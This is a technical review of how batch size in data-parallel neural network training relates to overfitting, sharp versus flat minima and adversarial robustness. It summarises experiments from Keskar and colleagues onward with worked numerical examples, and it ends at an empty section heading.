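# Large-Batch Parallel Training: Effects on Overfitting and Adversarial Robustness

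## Batch size, overfitting and adversarial robustness

Large-batch training speeds up the training of a neural network by spreading the work over many processors. A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Each step uses a group of examples called a batch. Processors can divide up a batch and work on it at the same time, so a larger batch keeps more of them busy. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) reports that training an image classifier took 29 hours on 8 graphics processors with batches of 256 images, and one hour on 256 processors with batches of 8,192.

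Researchers have long disagreed about whether using large batches to speed up training makes a network worse on new examples or easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Much of the disagreement comes from comparisons that held different things fixed.

### One update, on one device or many

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each example i in the batch, the computer works out a gradient, ∇ℓᵢ(w), which gives the direction in which a change to the weights w would raise that example's loss fastest. It averages the gradients of all B examples, multiplies the average by the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights:

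w_new = w − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w)

That is one update, and B is the batch size. An epoch is one pass through all the training data.

Under data parallelism, which He, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, describe as a dominant practice in distributed training, every device holds an identical copy of the network and a share of the batch. Each device averages the gradients of its own examples. The devices then average their averages, and every copy makes the same update. If K devices hold n examples each, the arithmetic is:

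(1/K) · Σ over devices [ (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w) ] = (1/Kn) · Σ over all examples ∇ℓᵢ(w)

The right-hand side is the gradient of a single batch of Kn examples. For example, a network with one weight might be trained on two devices, one with examples whose gradients are 1 and 3, and the other with examples whose gradients are 2 and 6. The device averages are 2 and 4, and their average is 3, which is also the average of all four gradients. For this reason, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) treats batch size and the amount of data parallelism as one quantity.

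Processing the same four examples as two small batches in a row would give a different result. If the weight starts at 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first batch moves the weight to 9.8, so the second batch's gradient is computed at 9.8, whereas the parallel version computes every gradient at 10.

Gradient accumulation produces a large batch without extra devices. Each device adds up the gradients from several small passes before updating the weights. The effective batch size is the number of examples per device, times the number of devices, times the number of accumulated passes. With 1,024 devices, 8 examples on each and 4 accumulated passes, one update uses 1,024 × 8 × 4 = 32,768 examples. A single device could compute the same update by accumulating 4,096 passes of 8 examples, but far more slowly. A reported batch size of 8 can therefore mean 8 per device and 32,768 per update.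 *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) advises against accumulation unless several devices hold copies of the model, partly because storing the accumulated gradient takes memory that a small batch would not need.

The equivalence holds only if all the gradients are computed at the same weights and the devices hold equal shares of the batch or weight their averages accordingly. Goyal and colleagues point out that the standard communication routines add gradients rather than average them, so the program must divide by Kn. Dividing only by n makes its steps K times too large. Batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, is an exception because it rescales values inside the network using the mean and variance of a group of examples. One example's loss therefore depends on which others are in the group. Goyal and colleagues kept that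 group at 32 images per device however many devices they added. An experiment that lets the group grow with B changes both the batch size and the normalization.

### Less noise and fewer updates

The gradient over a batch estimates the gradient over all the data, and the random difference between them is the gradient noise. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains that the variance of this noise is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. Suppose that the true gradient for some weight is 0.1, and that the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of 1 around it. The table gives the noise left after averaging and the number of updates in one epoch of 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set of small photographs that many of these experiments use.

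| Batch size | Variance of the noise | Standard deviation | Updates per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.088 | 391 |
| 8,192 | 0.00012 | 0.011 | 7 |
| 32,768 | 0.00003 | 0.0055 | 2 |

At B = 128 the noise is nearly as large as the gradient, so a fair number of updates will move this weight the wrong way. At B = 8,192 the noise is about a ninth of the gradient, because making the batch 64 times larger divides the variance by 64 and the standard deviation by 8. These figures assume independent draws. When batches are drawn without repeats from a finite set of D examples, the variance scales with 1/B − 1/D instead, and it reaches zero when the batch is the whole training set.

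The learning rate also affects how much the noise moves the weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) treats the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, as a kind of temperature for training. Raising B alone lowers the temperature, but raising η in proportion can hold it constant until the updates become too large for stable training.

The number of updates per epoch, shown in the last column of the table, matters at least as much as the noise. Counting the final partial batch, each epoch has 391 updates at B = 128 and 7 at B = 8,192. Over 200 epochs, the small-batch network gets 78,200 updates and the large-batch network gets 1,400. If both networks use the same learning rate, the large-batch network may not have moved far from its random starting point.

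An experimenter can give both networks the same number of updates, but at B = 8,192 that takes more than 11,000 epochs. The choice between matching epochs and matching updates is partly a choice between equal computation and roughly equal time, provided there are enough processors and communication between them is fast. In the tasks where Shallue and colleagues tried both, large batches gave lower error for a fixed number of updates, because they used more data, and small batches gave lower error for a fixed number of epochs, because they made more updates. A third option is to train each network until it stops improving, which avoids fixing the number of epochs or updates but can take impractically long.

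### Three ways to do worse

A large-batch network that scores badly on new data may have any of three problems, and you can't tell which from the test score alone. The figures here are invented percentages of images classified correctly.

| Problem | Small batch: training / new data | Large batch: training / new data | Train-test gap, small and large | Large-batch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider train-test gap, with a closer fit to the training data | 96 / 92 | 99 / 90 | 4 and 9 | 2 |
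| Large-batch gap at equal training loss | 99 / 92 | 99 / 89 | 7 and 10 | 3 |
| Unfinished training | 99 / 92 | 90 / 87 | 7 and 3 | 5 |

The train-test gap is the difference between one network's results on training data and on new data, while the large-batch gap is the difference between two networks' results on new data. Many papers call the large-batch gap the "generalization gap", but other writers use that term for the train-test gap. The two gaps can be very different. The unfinished network has the smallest train-test gap in the table but the worst score on new data, which more updates or larger steps may be enough to fix.

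When the large-batch network fits its training data better but predicts new data worse, it has overfitted in the ordinary sense, learning peculiarities of the training examples at the expense of what they have in common with others. A wide gap between training and test accuracy does not by itself prove this. If training accuracy rises from 96% to 100% while accuracy on new data stays at 92%, the gap doubles, but the network predicts new data as accurately as before. Lavie and colleagues review cases of "benign overfitting", in which a model fits every training example exactly and still predicts new data well.

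When the training losses are equal, the train-test gap is also wider, but no measurement on the training data would show that the networks had found different solutions. This case most needs an explanation based on noise or the shape of the loss, because neither a lack of training nor a closer fit to the training data can account for the gap.

In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at each of eight batch sizes, searching for the best learning rate at each size. Increasing the batch size from 2,048 to 16,384 lowered the training loss from 0.058 to 0.019 but also lowered the test accuracy from 94.9% to 92.5%. The network trained with a batch size of 8,192 had almost the same training loss as the one trained at 16,384 (0.017 against 0.019) but was about two points more accurate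 on test images. At the smallest batch size, 256, the network was undertrained, with a training loss of 0.232 and a test accuracy of 93.5%, because 9,765 updates at that size amount to only 50 epochs.

With equal updates, the network at B = 16,384 trained for about 3,200 epochs. Smith and colleagues found that stopping it after fewer updates did not raise its accuracy, which suggests that it had not gone over the same images too often. When the experiment used equal epochs instead, large batches did worse on both the training and the test images, which is consistent with unfinished training.

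Shallue and colleagues saw overfitting at large batch sizes on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They first tried a stronger penalty on large weights and artificial noise in the gradients, but both failed. They then reduced the overfitting with label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain. This lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones.

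### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Unlike the ordinary new data discussed so far, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that changes too small for people to notice could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an illustration in which a network labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical.

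By convention, ε (epsilon) is the limit on how much an adversarial example may differ from the original image. Under the most common rule, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, a pixel at 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same limit 8/255, or about 0.03. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified this kind of limit by arguing that a classifier should not change its answer because of differences too small for the image format to record. For an 8-bit image, those are differences smaller than 1/255 of the range.

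They also explained how such small changes can matter. Consider a network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, with 3,072 inputs (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels) and weights all of size 0.1. Changing every input by 0.01 in a random direction typically shifts the sum by about 0.06, because the changes mostly cancel. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, they all increase the sum, by about 3.1 in total. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing the signs of the weights, and it grows with the number of inputs.

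The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to any network whose gradients the attacker can compute:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. FGSM raises the loss using its gradient with respect to the pixels, whereas training lowers the loss using its gradient with respect to the weights. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's gradient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. They defended this large ε by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white and remain easy for people to read.

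FGSM takes one step and assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its design aims at speed and not at the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which here moves any pixel beyond the limit back to it. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can go to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. A fourth step in the same direction would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. Attackers often repeat the whole procedure from several random starting points within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of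 several images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

FGSM and PGD in this form are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. An attacker without the weights can use a query attack, submitting inputs to the target and comparing the outputs to learn which changes help. Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the target. This works because networks with different designs, or even different training data, often make the same mistakes. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, the digit classifier failed on 89.4% of examples made from its own gradients and 40.9% of those made on a second network.

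Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated ε. If a network classifies 9,400 of 10,000 test images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 5,000 of those, its robust accuracy is 44%. The figure means little unless the attack is named, because it varies with the attack. For example, a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks had 46% accuracy under white-box PGD and 64% under transfer attacks. A network that withstands one attack may still fail under a stronger one.

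Accuracy under attack also depends on accuracy on clean images. A network that starts with 9,100 correct images and loses the same 5,000 ends at 41%, three points lower, although the attack caused no more errors. A large-batch network with lower clean accuracy can therefore look less robust for that reason alone.

### The suspected chain

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, proposed an explanation for why larger batches would lead to worse results on new data. On this account, a larger batch makes the gradient less noisy, and with little noise the weights settle into a sharp minimum, a low point where a slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply. The noise of small batches would have moved the weights out of the sharp minimum and let them reach a flatter one. The loss on new data differs slightly from the loss on the training data,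 and near a sharp minimum that slight difference makes the loss much higher, so accuracy on new data falls.

Each step is open to challenge. The learning rate can make up for some of the lost noise. Goyal and colleagues attributed the problems with large batches on ImageNet to difficulties early in training that a better learning rate schedule removes, and Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches are necessarily harmful. Smith and colleagues still found a loss of accuracy at very large batch sizes after tuning the learning rate and equalizing the number of updates. That result supports a benefit from noise, but it does not show that sharpness explains the benefit.

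Sharp minima may also make a network less robust. Keskar and colleagues described robustness to changes in the data and robustness to changes in the weights as dependent on each other. There is reason to expect some connection because the first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change to an image can have the same effect on that layer as a small change to its weights. But sharpness describes how one change to the weights affects the average loss over many examples, while an attacker chooses a separate change for every image, so a network in a flat minimum could still fail under PGD.

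## The 2016 experiments that found worse test accuracy with large batches

Before 2016, practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues measured the difference on six classifiers and looked for its cause in the shape of the loss around each trained network. They found sharp minima, but researchers still disagree about whether these explain the difference.

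### Six networks at two batch sizes

One network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, another classified speech sounds from TIMIT, and four classified photographs. Keskar and colleagues built a shallow network and a deeper one for each of two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes instead of 10.

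They trained every network with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, which meant 5,000 photographs, 6,000 digits or about 72,000 speech samples. Both versions used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts each weight's step using its recent gradients. Training continued until the loss stopped improving, with no limit on epochs. They ran each experiment five times from different random weights. The table gives the average percentage of examples classified correctly.

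| Network | Training accuracy: small / large batch | Test accuracy: small / large batch | Large-batch gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66 / 99.92 | 98.03 / 97.81 | 0.22 |
| TIMIT | 99.99 / 98.35 | 64.02 / 59.45 | 4.57 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 99.89 / 99.66 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 99.99 / 99.99 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 99.56 / 99.88 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 3.13 |
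| CIFAR-100, deeper | 99.10 / 99.57 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 5.27 |

Large-batch training gave lower test accuracy in all six cases, by more than the usual variation between runs. On MNIST the difference was only 22 of the 10,000 test images. On the deeper CIFAR-100 network it was more than five percentage points, although the large-batch version had slightly higher training accuracy. On TIMIT, the large-batch runs averaged 1.6 points lower in training accuracy and varied a good deal, so unfinished training may account for part of the gap.

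The experiments did not fix the number of epochs, so large batches were not penalized for making fewer updates per epoch (10 against 196 on CIFAR-10). But Keskar and colleagues do not mention tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. All six networks also used batch normalization, which may have behaved differently at different batch sizes.

### Why Keskar and colleagues ruled out overfitting

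Keskar and colleagues denied that the gap was overfitting in the usual statistical sense, by which they meant that test accuracy peaks and then declines as the network learns the peculiarities of its training examples. They plotted training and test accuracy by epoch for the TIMIT network and the shallow CIFAR-10 network, which they considered typical of the six. Test accuracy did not peak and then decline, so stopping earlier would not have recovered the lost accuracy. Smith and colleagues later found the same thing with a tuned learning rate.

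The lack of a peak in test accuracy is good evidence that the large-batch networks had not trained for too long. It is weaker evidence that they had learned no more peculiarities of the training data than the small-batch networks, because a network could learn those steadily from the start and never show a peak. Both had wide gaps between training and test accuracy. The deeper CIFAR-100 network classified over 99% of its training images correctly and about 60% of new ones, with either batch size. Keskar and colleagues attributed that gap to the choice of network and set it aside, because they wanted to explain the difference between the two batch sizes.

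They also considered whether large batches get stuck at saddle points, where the loss is level but curves downward in some directions. They concluded that their data instead supported two related explanations: large-batch training settles into a minimum close to where it started, and that minimum is of a different kind from the ones small batches reach. The small-batch solutions were 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as the large-batch solutions. This may be simply because small-batch training makes about 20 times as many updates per epoch.

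### Where the drop begins, and what happens after a switch

Keskar and colleagues trained two of the networks for 100 epochs at each of several batch sizes. Test accuracy dropped markedly above a batch size of about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network (roughly 1% of the training data) and about 15,000 for the TIMIT network (roughly 2%). They report similar thresholds for the other four networks.

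Because every run lasted 100 epochs, a larger batch also meant fewer updates. The CIFAR-10 network was updated 10,000 times at a batch size of 500 and 1,000 times at 5,000. The threshold could therefore be where the gradient noise becomes too weak, as they proposed, or where the updates become too few. Their sharpness measurements do not show which explanation is right, because sharpness rose with batch size but rose much more slowly around the threshold, where accuracy began to drop.

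In another experiment, the researchers switched from small to large batches during training. They trained a network for 100 epochs with batches of 256 and saved its weights after every epoch. They then trained each of the 100 saved copies for another 100 epochs with large batches. When the switch came after only a few epochs, the final network was as inaccurate and as sharp as one trained with large batches throughout. Later switches produced more accurate and less sharp networks.

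Keskar and colleagues inferred that small-batch training has an exploratory phase that finds a flat region, after which large batches can complete the training. On CIFAR-10, however, 20 epochs of small batches already amount to almost 4,000 updates, so switching to large batches late also gives the network many more updates than using large batches throughout.

### How they measured sharpness

Keskar and colleagues first computed the loss at points along a straight line through the weights of a small-batch and a large-batch solution for the same network. The loss rose much more steeply around the large-batch solution. A line covers only one direction out of millions, so they also wanted a single number for how steeply the loss rises in the whole neighbourhood of a solution.

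The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, would have provided one. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature of the loss in a particular direction, and the largest belongs to the direction that curves upward most. Computing eigenvalues for these networks would have cost too much, so Keskar and colleagues searched for the worst small change to the weights. They allowed each weight wᵢ to move by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1), looked for the highest loss within those limits, and calculated:

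sharpness = 100 × (highest loss − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.5 may move by up to 0.0015. The search resembles an adversarial attack aimed at the weights instead of the pixels. They stopped it after ten steps to save time, so the true maximum could be higher. These are the averages for ε = 0.001:

| Network | Small batch | Large batch | Ratio |
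|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.23 | 205.14 | 167 |
| TIMIT | 1.39 | 310.64 | 223 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 28.58 | 707.23 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 8.68 | 925.32 | 107 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 29.85 | 258.75 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, deeper | 12.83 | 421.84 | 33 |

When the training loss is close to zero, a sharpness of 28.6 means the worst small change to the weights raises the loss by about 0.29, and a sharpness of 707 means it raises the loss by about 7.1. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3, so changing each weight by a few thousandths can make the large-batch CIFAR-10 network far worse than guessing.

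A single unusual direction could have produced such a high sharpness score, so the researchers repeated the search using only changes confined to 100 random directions. The same network still scored 2.2 with small batches and 137 with large ones. However, the loss around a large-batch solution rose steeply in only a small part of the space, about 5% in their example, and was fairly flat elsewhere.

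In the two tables, large batches made the MNIST network 167 times sharper and lowered its test accuracy by 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network became 9 times sharper and lost 3.1 points. The tasks differ in difficulty, so this comparison cannot refute the sharpness explanation, but it shows that a given increase in sharpness does not lower accuracy by a fixed amount.

The better-supported half of the claim is that large batches lead to sharper minima. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) compared batch sizes of 10 and 512 on 1,000 MNIST digits and found larger Hessian eigenvalues at 512. Both runs used the same learning rate and number of updates, so a shortage of updates cannot explain the result. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), which tested the networks against adversarial attacks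 as well, also found larger eigenvalues with larger batches.

### How noise might lead to flat minima

Keskar and colleagues used basins of attraction to explain how noise could move the weights out of a sharp minimum. A minimum's basin is the set of weight values from which training without noise would reach that minimum. If a sharp minimum has a narrow basin, a modest random push can move the weights out of it, while the same push would leave them inside the wide basin of a flat minimum. The noise at a batch size of 5,000 has less than a quarter of the standard deviation it has at 256, and on this account it is too weak to push the weights out of the first basin they enter.

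They tracked sharpness during training to see whether it followed this pattern. While the loss was still high, sharpness was similar for small and large batches. As the loss fell, sharpness increased rapidly with large batches, but with small batches it stayed level for a time and then decreased.

To explain why flat minima should predict new data better, Keskar and colleagues cited the principle of minimum description length as well as the mismatch between training and test loss. The principle favours the model that takes the least information to write down. If any value from 0.4 to 0.6 will do for a weight, one digit is enough to record it, whereas four are needed if only 0.5137 will do. Weights at a flat minimum can be rounded with little change in the loss, so they have a shorter description.

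Some results in their appendix fit this explanation poorly. They retrained the four photograph classifiers on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images (data augmentation). With augmentation at both batch sizes, the deeper CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% test accuracy with large batches and 63.1% with small ones. The deeper CIFAR-10 network did about equally well at both sizes, and the two shallow networks were still 1.1 and 1.5 points less accurate with large batches. Yet the large-batch minima remained sharp, with a sharpness value of 271 for the deeper CIFAR-100 network.

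Keskar and colleagues also tried taking several small steps on each large batch, with a penalty for moving far. On TIMIT this raised the large-batch test accuracy from 59.5% to 61.9%, while sharpness tripled from 311 to 928. They took the remaining sharpness as a sign that they had not fully solved the problem. It could equally mean that sharpness, at least by this measure, had not caused the networks' lower accuracy.

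### The same function at a flat minimum and a sharp one

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) cast doubt on the idea that sharp minima generalize worse. They showed mathematically that the weights of a common type of network can be changed to alter its sharpness without altering any of its predictions.

A network with two weights is enough to show how. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, so its output is w₁w₂ times the input. If the only training example has an input of 1 and a correct answer of 1, half the squared error is:

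L = (w₁w₂ − 1)² / 2

The loss is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) satisfy this, and with either pair the network returns its input unchanged, so they do equally well on any new data. At a zero-loss point the Hessian has the rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). Its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂², so the largest is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives the expression w₁² + w₂² for a larger family of such models.

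Adding 0.01 to w₂ shows the difference. At (1, 1) the product becomes 1.01 and the loss 0.00005. At (10, 0.1) the product becomes 1.1 and the loss 0.005, a hundred times as much.

The same trick works in larger networks with rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of these units by 10 and dividing all the weights coming out by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is as large as you like, and that in deep networks many eigenvalues can be made large at once.

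Dinh and colleagues' proof also covers the measure that Keskar and colleagues used. That measure lets larger weights vary more, which offsets part of the rescaling, but the "+ 1" in its limits prevents a complete offset. With ε = 0.001, the highest loss within the limits is about 9 times greater at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), compared with a 50-fold difference in the eigenvalue. For networks with their ordinary weights, Dinh and colleagues could not find the same problem in the version of the measure that searches only random directions.

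They did not dispute that networks at flatter minima had usually predicted better in earlier experiments, but they argued that flatness could not be the reason if the same function can be represented by minima of almost any sharpness.

### Whether training produces such rescaling

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, call networks rescaled by stretching one layer and shrinking another artificial, and think SGD would be unlikely to reach them. Keskar and colleagues changed the batch size and did not rescale layers by hand. Sharpness could still predict accuracy among the networks that training produces.

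The two-weight network gives this reply some support. If r is the error w₁w₂ − y on a batch whose average answer is y, one update subtracts ηr·w₂ from w₁ and ηr·w₁ from w₂. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives:

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (w₁² − w₂²)

Unless the steps are very large, the difference between the squares of the two weights can only shrink during training. This difference is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1), so training that starts with both weights smaller than 1 will not end at (10, 0.1), whatever the batch size.

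But if the training answers scatter around 1, the error r in the same formula keeps fluctuating even after the network has learned the average, and it fluctuates more with smaller batches. The squares then even out faster, which lowers the largest eigenvalue. In this example, small batches lead to a flatter minimum, as Keskar and colleagues proposed, but the function the network has learned is no better.

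Something similar may happen in full-sized networks. In *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019), the largest eigenvalue differed between runs with identical settings, but the estimates became roughly consistent after a correction for rescaling. Batch normalization also matters, because multiplying the weights just before it by any positive number doesn't change the output, but doubling them cuts the curvature with respect to those weights to a quarter. Keskar and colleagues used batch normalization throughout, so a small-batch network that had travelled further and ended with larger weights could look flatter for that reason alone.

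### Tests of sharpness as a predictor

Kaur and colleagues tested the link on networks actually trained with SGD. They trained an 11-layer image classifier without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 until it got 99% of the training images right, using batch sizes of 100 and 5,000 and a range of learning rates. At a batch size of 100, raising the learning rate lowered the largest eigenvalue and improved test accuracy, as the sharp-minimum account predicts. At 5,000, raising the learning rate still lowered the eigenvalue, but past a point accuracy stopped improving. Some small-batch and large-batch networks had about the same eigenvalue, but the small-batch ones were much more accurate.

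The learning rate limits sharpness because updates become unstable where the curvature is too high. Near a minimum, each update multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature in that direction. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights move away from the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, training cannot settle where the curvature is above 20. The large-batch networks ended with Hessian eigenvalues close to this limit, so their sharpness depended mainly on the learning rate and little on gradient noise.

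Kaur and colleagues also raised the batch size and the learning rate together, for example raising the batch size from 100 to 500 and the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.025. Test accuracy stayed about the same, but the largest eigenvalue fell. The larger batch therefore led to a flatter minimum, the opposite of what the 2016 experiments found.

They then used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks flat minima by lowering the highest loss among nearby weights. If sharpness caused the large-batch gap, SAM should have narrowed it. SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue at both batch sizes, but it raised test accuracy only at batch size 100. At 5,000, strong SAM settings could lower accuracy. These results come from one network architecture and one image dataset. They also cover only the largest eigenvalue, and a better measure of sharpness might track test accuracy more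 closely.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried such a measure. Adaptive sharpness limits the change to each weight in proportion to that weight's size, which removes the effect of rescaling. With a limit of 0.1%, both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) can reach a product of at most 1.002001, so the measure treats them alike. They looked for a correlation between adaptive sharpness and errors on new data in several sets of networks:

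- Among 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. A negative correlation means that the sharper networks made fewer errors.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, adaptive sharpness did not identify the ones with the fewest errors on ImageNet. On unusual images such as sketches, the flatter versions consistently did worse.
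- Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

They also trained 200 ResNet-18 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Sharpness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but not across all 200. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. A 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues had found a strong correlation across many small image classifiers, but Dziugaite and colleagues objected that pooling so many settings could hide the cases where a measure fails.

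In these CIFAR-10 experiments, adaptive sharpness mostly correlated with the learning rate, and a high learning rate helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not set out to compare batch sizes. Their results are evidence against a general rule that flat minima generalize better, but a connection could still exist among networks with the same design and training method.

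### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Hybrid Dual-Batch and Cyclic Progressive Learning for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) still presents as background the original explanation that large batches often lead to sharp minima, which lead to lower test accuracy.

The most striking evidence against it comes from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. One of the techniques they used was weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. For each of ten random seeds, every version started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The table gives two measures of sharpness that correct for rescaling. A higher value means a sharper minimum on both, even on the one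 called "relative flatness".

| Regularization | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest network was the least accurate, and the sharpest was the most accurate. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat minima, led to sharper ones by these measures. But weight decay made the minimum sharper without significantly improving accuracy, and on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, SAM alone gave a slightly flatter minimum and better accuracy.

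Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate two rings of points, then moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the new points correctly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. Random labels, which a network can only memorize, produced far sharper minima. High sharpness can therefore accompany either memorization or a correct but intricate boundary, so you can't distinguish the two by sharpness alone.

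Part of the contrast in the table may come from how confident the networks are in their predictions. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) derive an exact formula for the curvature of the loss in the last layer of a convolutional network. For each image, the formula includes the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability the network gives to a class.

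Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives its answer a probability of 99%. Doubling its last-layer weights raises that to about 99.99% and changes none of its choices, but the curvature falls nearly a hundredfold. Relative flatness multiplies the curvature by the square of the weights, which makes up for only a factor of 4. The unregularized ResNet-18 had fitted essentially all its training images, while the version with augmentation and SAM had fitted about 98% of them. The unregularized network may have looked so flat largely because its predictions were so confident.

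Taleghani and colleagues report that their version of relative flatness correlates strongly with the train-test gap across several families of convolutional networks. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also supports a connection between flatness and the gap when the batch size changes. It derives a theoretical upper limit, or bound, on the gap that makes fuller use of flatness than an earlier bound. As the batch size for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 decreased, the actual gap narrowed. The new bound followed the gap and was only slightly above it, whereas the earlier bound rose.

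Their theory also predicts a small gap when the final weights vary little between training runs along the sharp directions, even if they vary a lot along the flat ones. A sharp direction therefore does little harm if every run ends at the same place along it. This is stronger support for flatness than a simple correlation, but a bound that follows the gap still does not show that sharpness causes the gap.

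Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, measure curvature relative to how much each change in the weights alters the network's predictions. They report that this measure of sharpness tracks accuracy on new data across batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512. They also offer a proof that flatter minima give better predictions, but their final bound on the train-test gap has sharpness in the denominator. The bound therefore gets tighter as sharpness increases, the opposite of what they conclude.

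Their experiments also have the problem of unequal updates. They trained for a fixed number of epochs at a fixed learning rate, so a network with a batch size of 512 made about a sixteenth as many updates as one with a batch size of 32. They acknowledge that the larger-batch network's training loss did not reach zero on CIFAR-10. Any shortfall in its test accuracy may come from unfinished training, regardless of how sharp or flat the loss was where training stopped.

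## Closing the gap with more updates and larger steps

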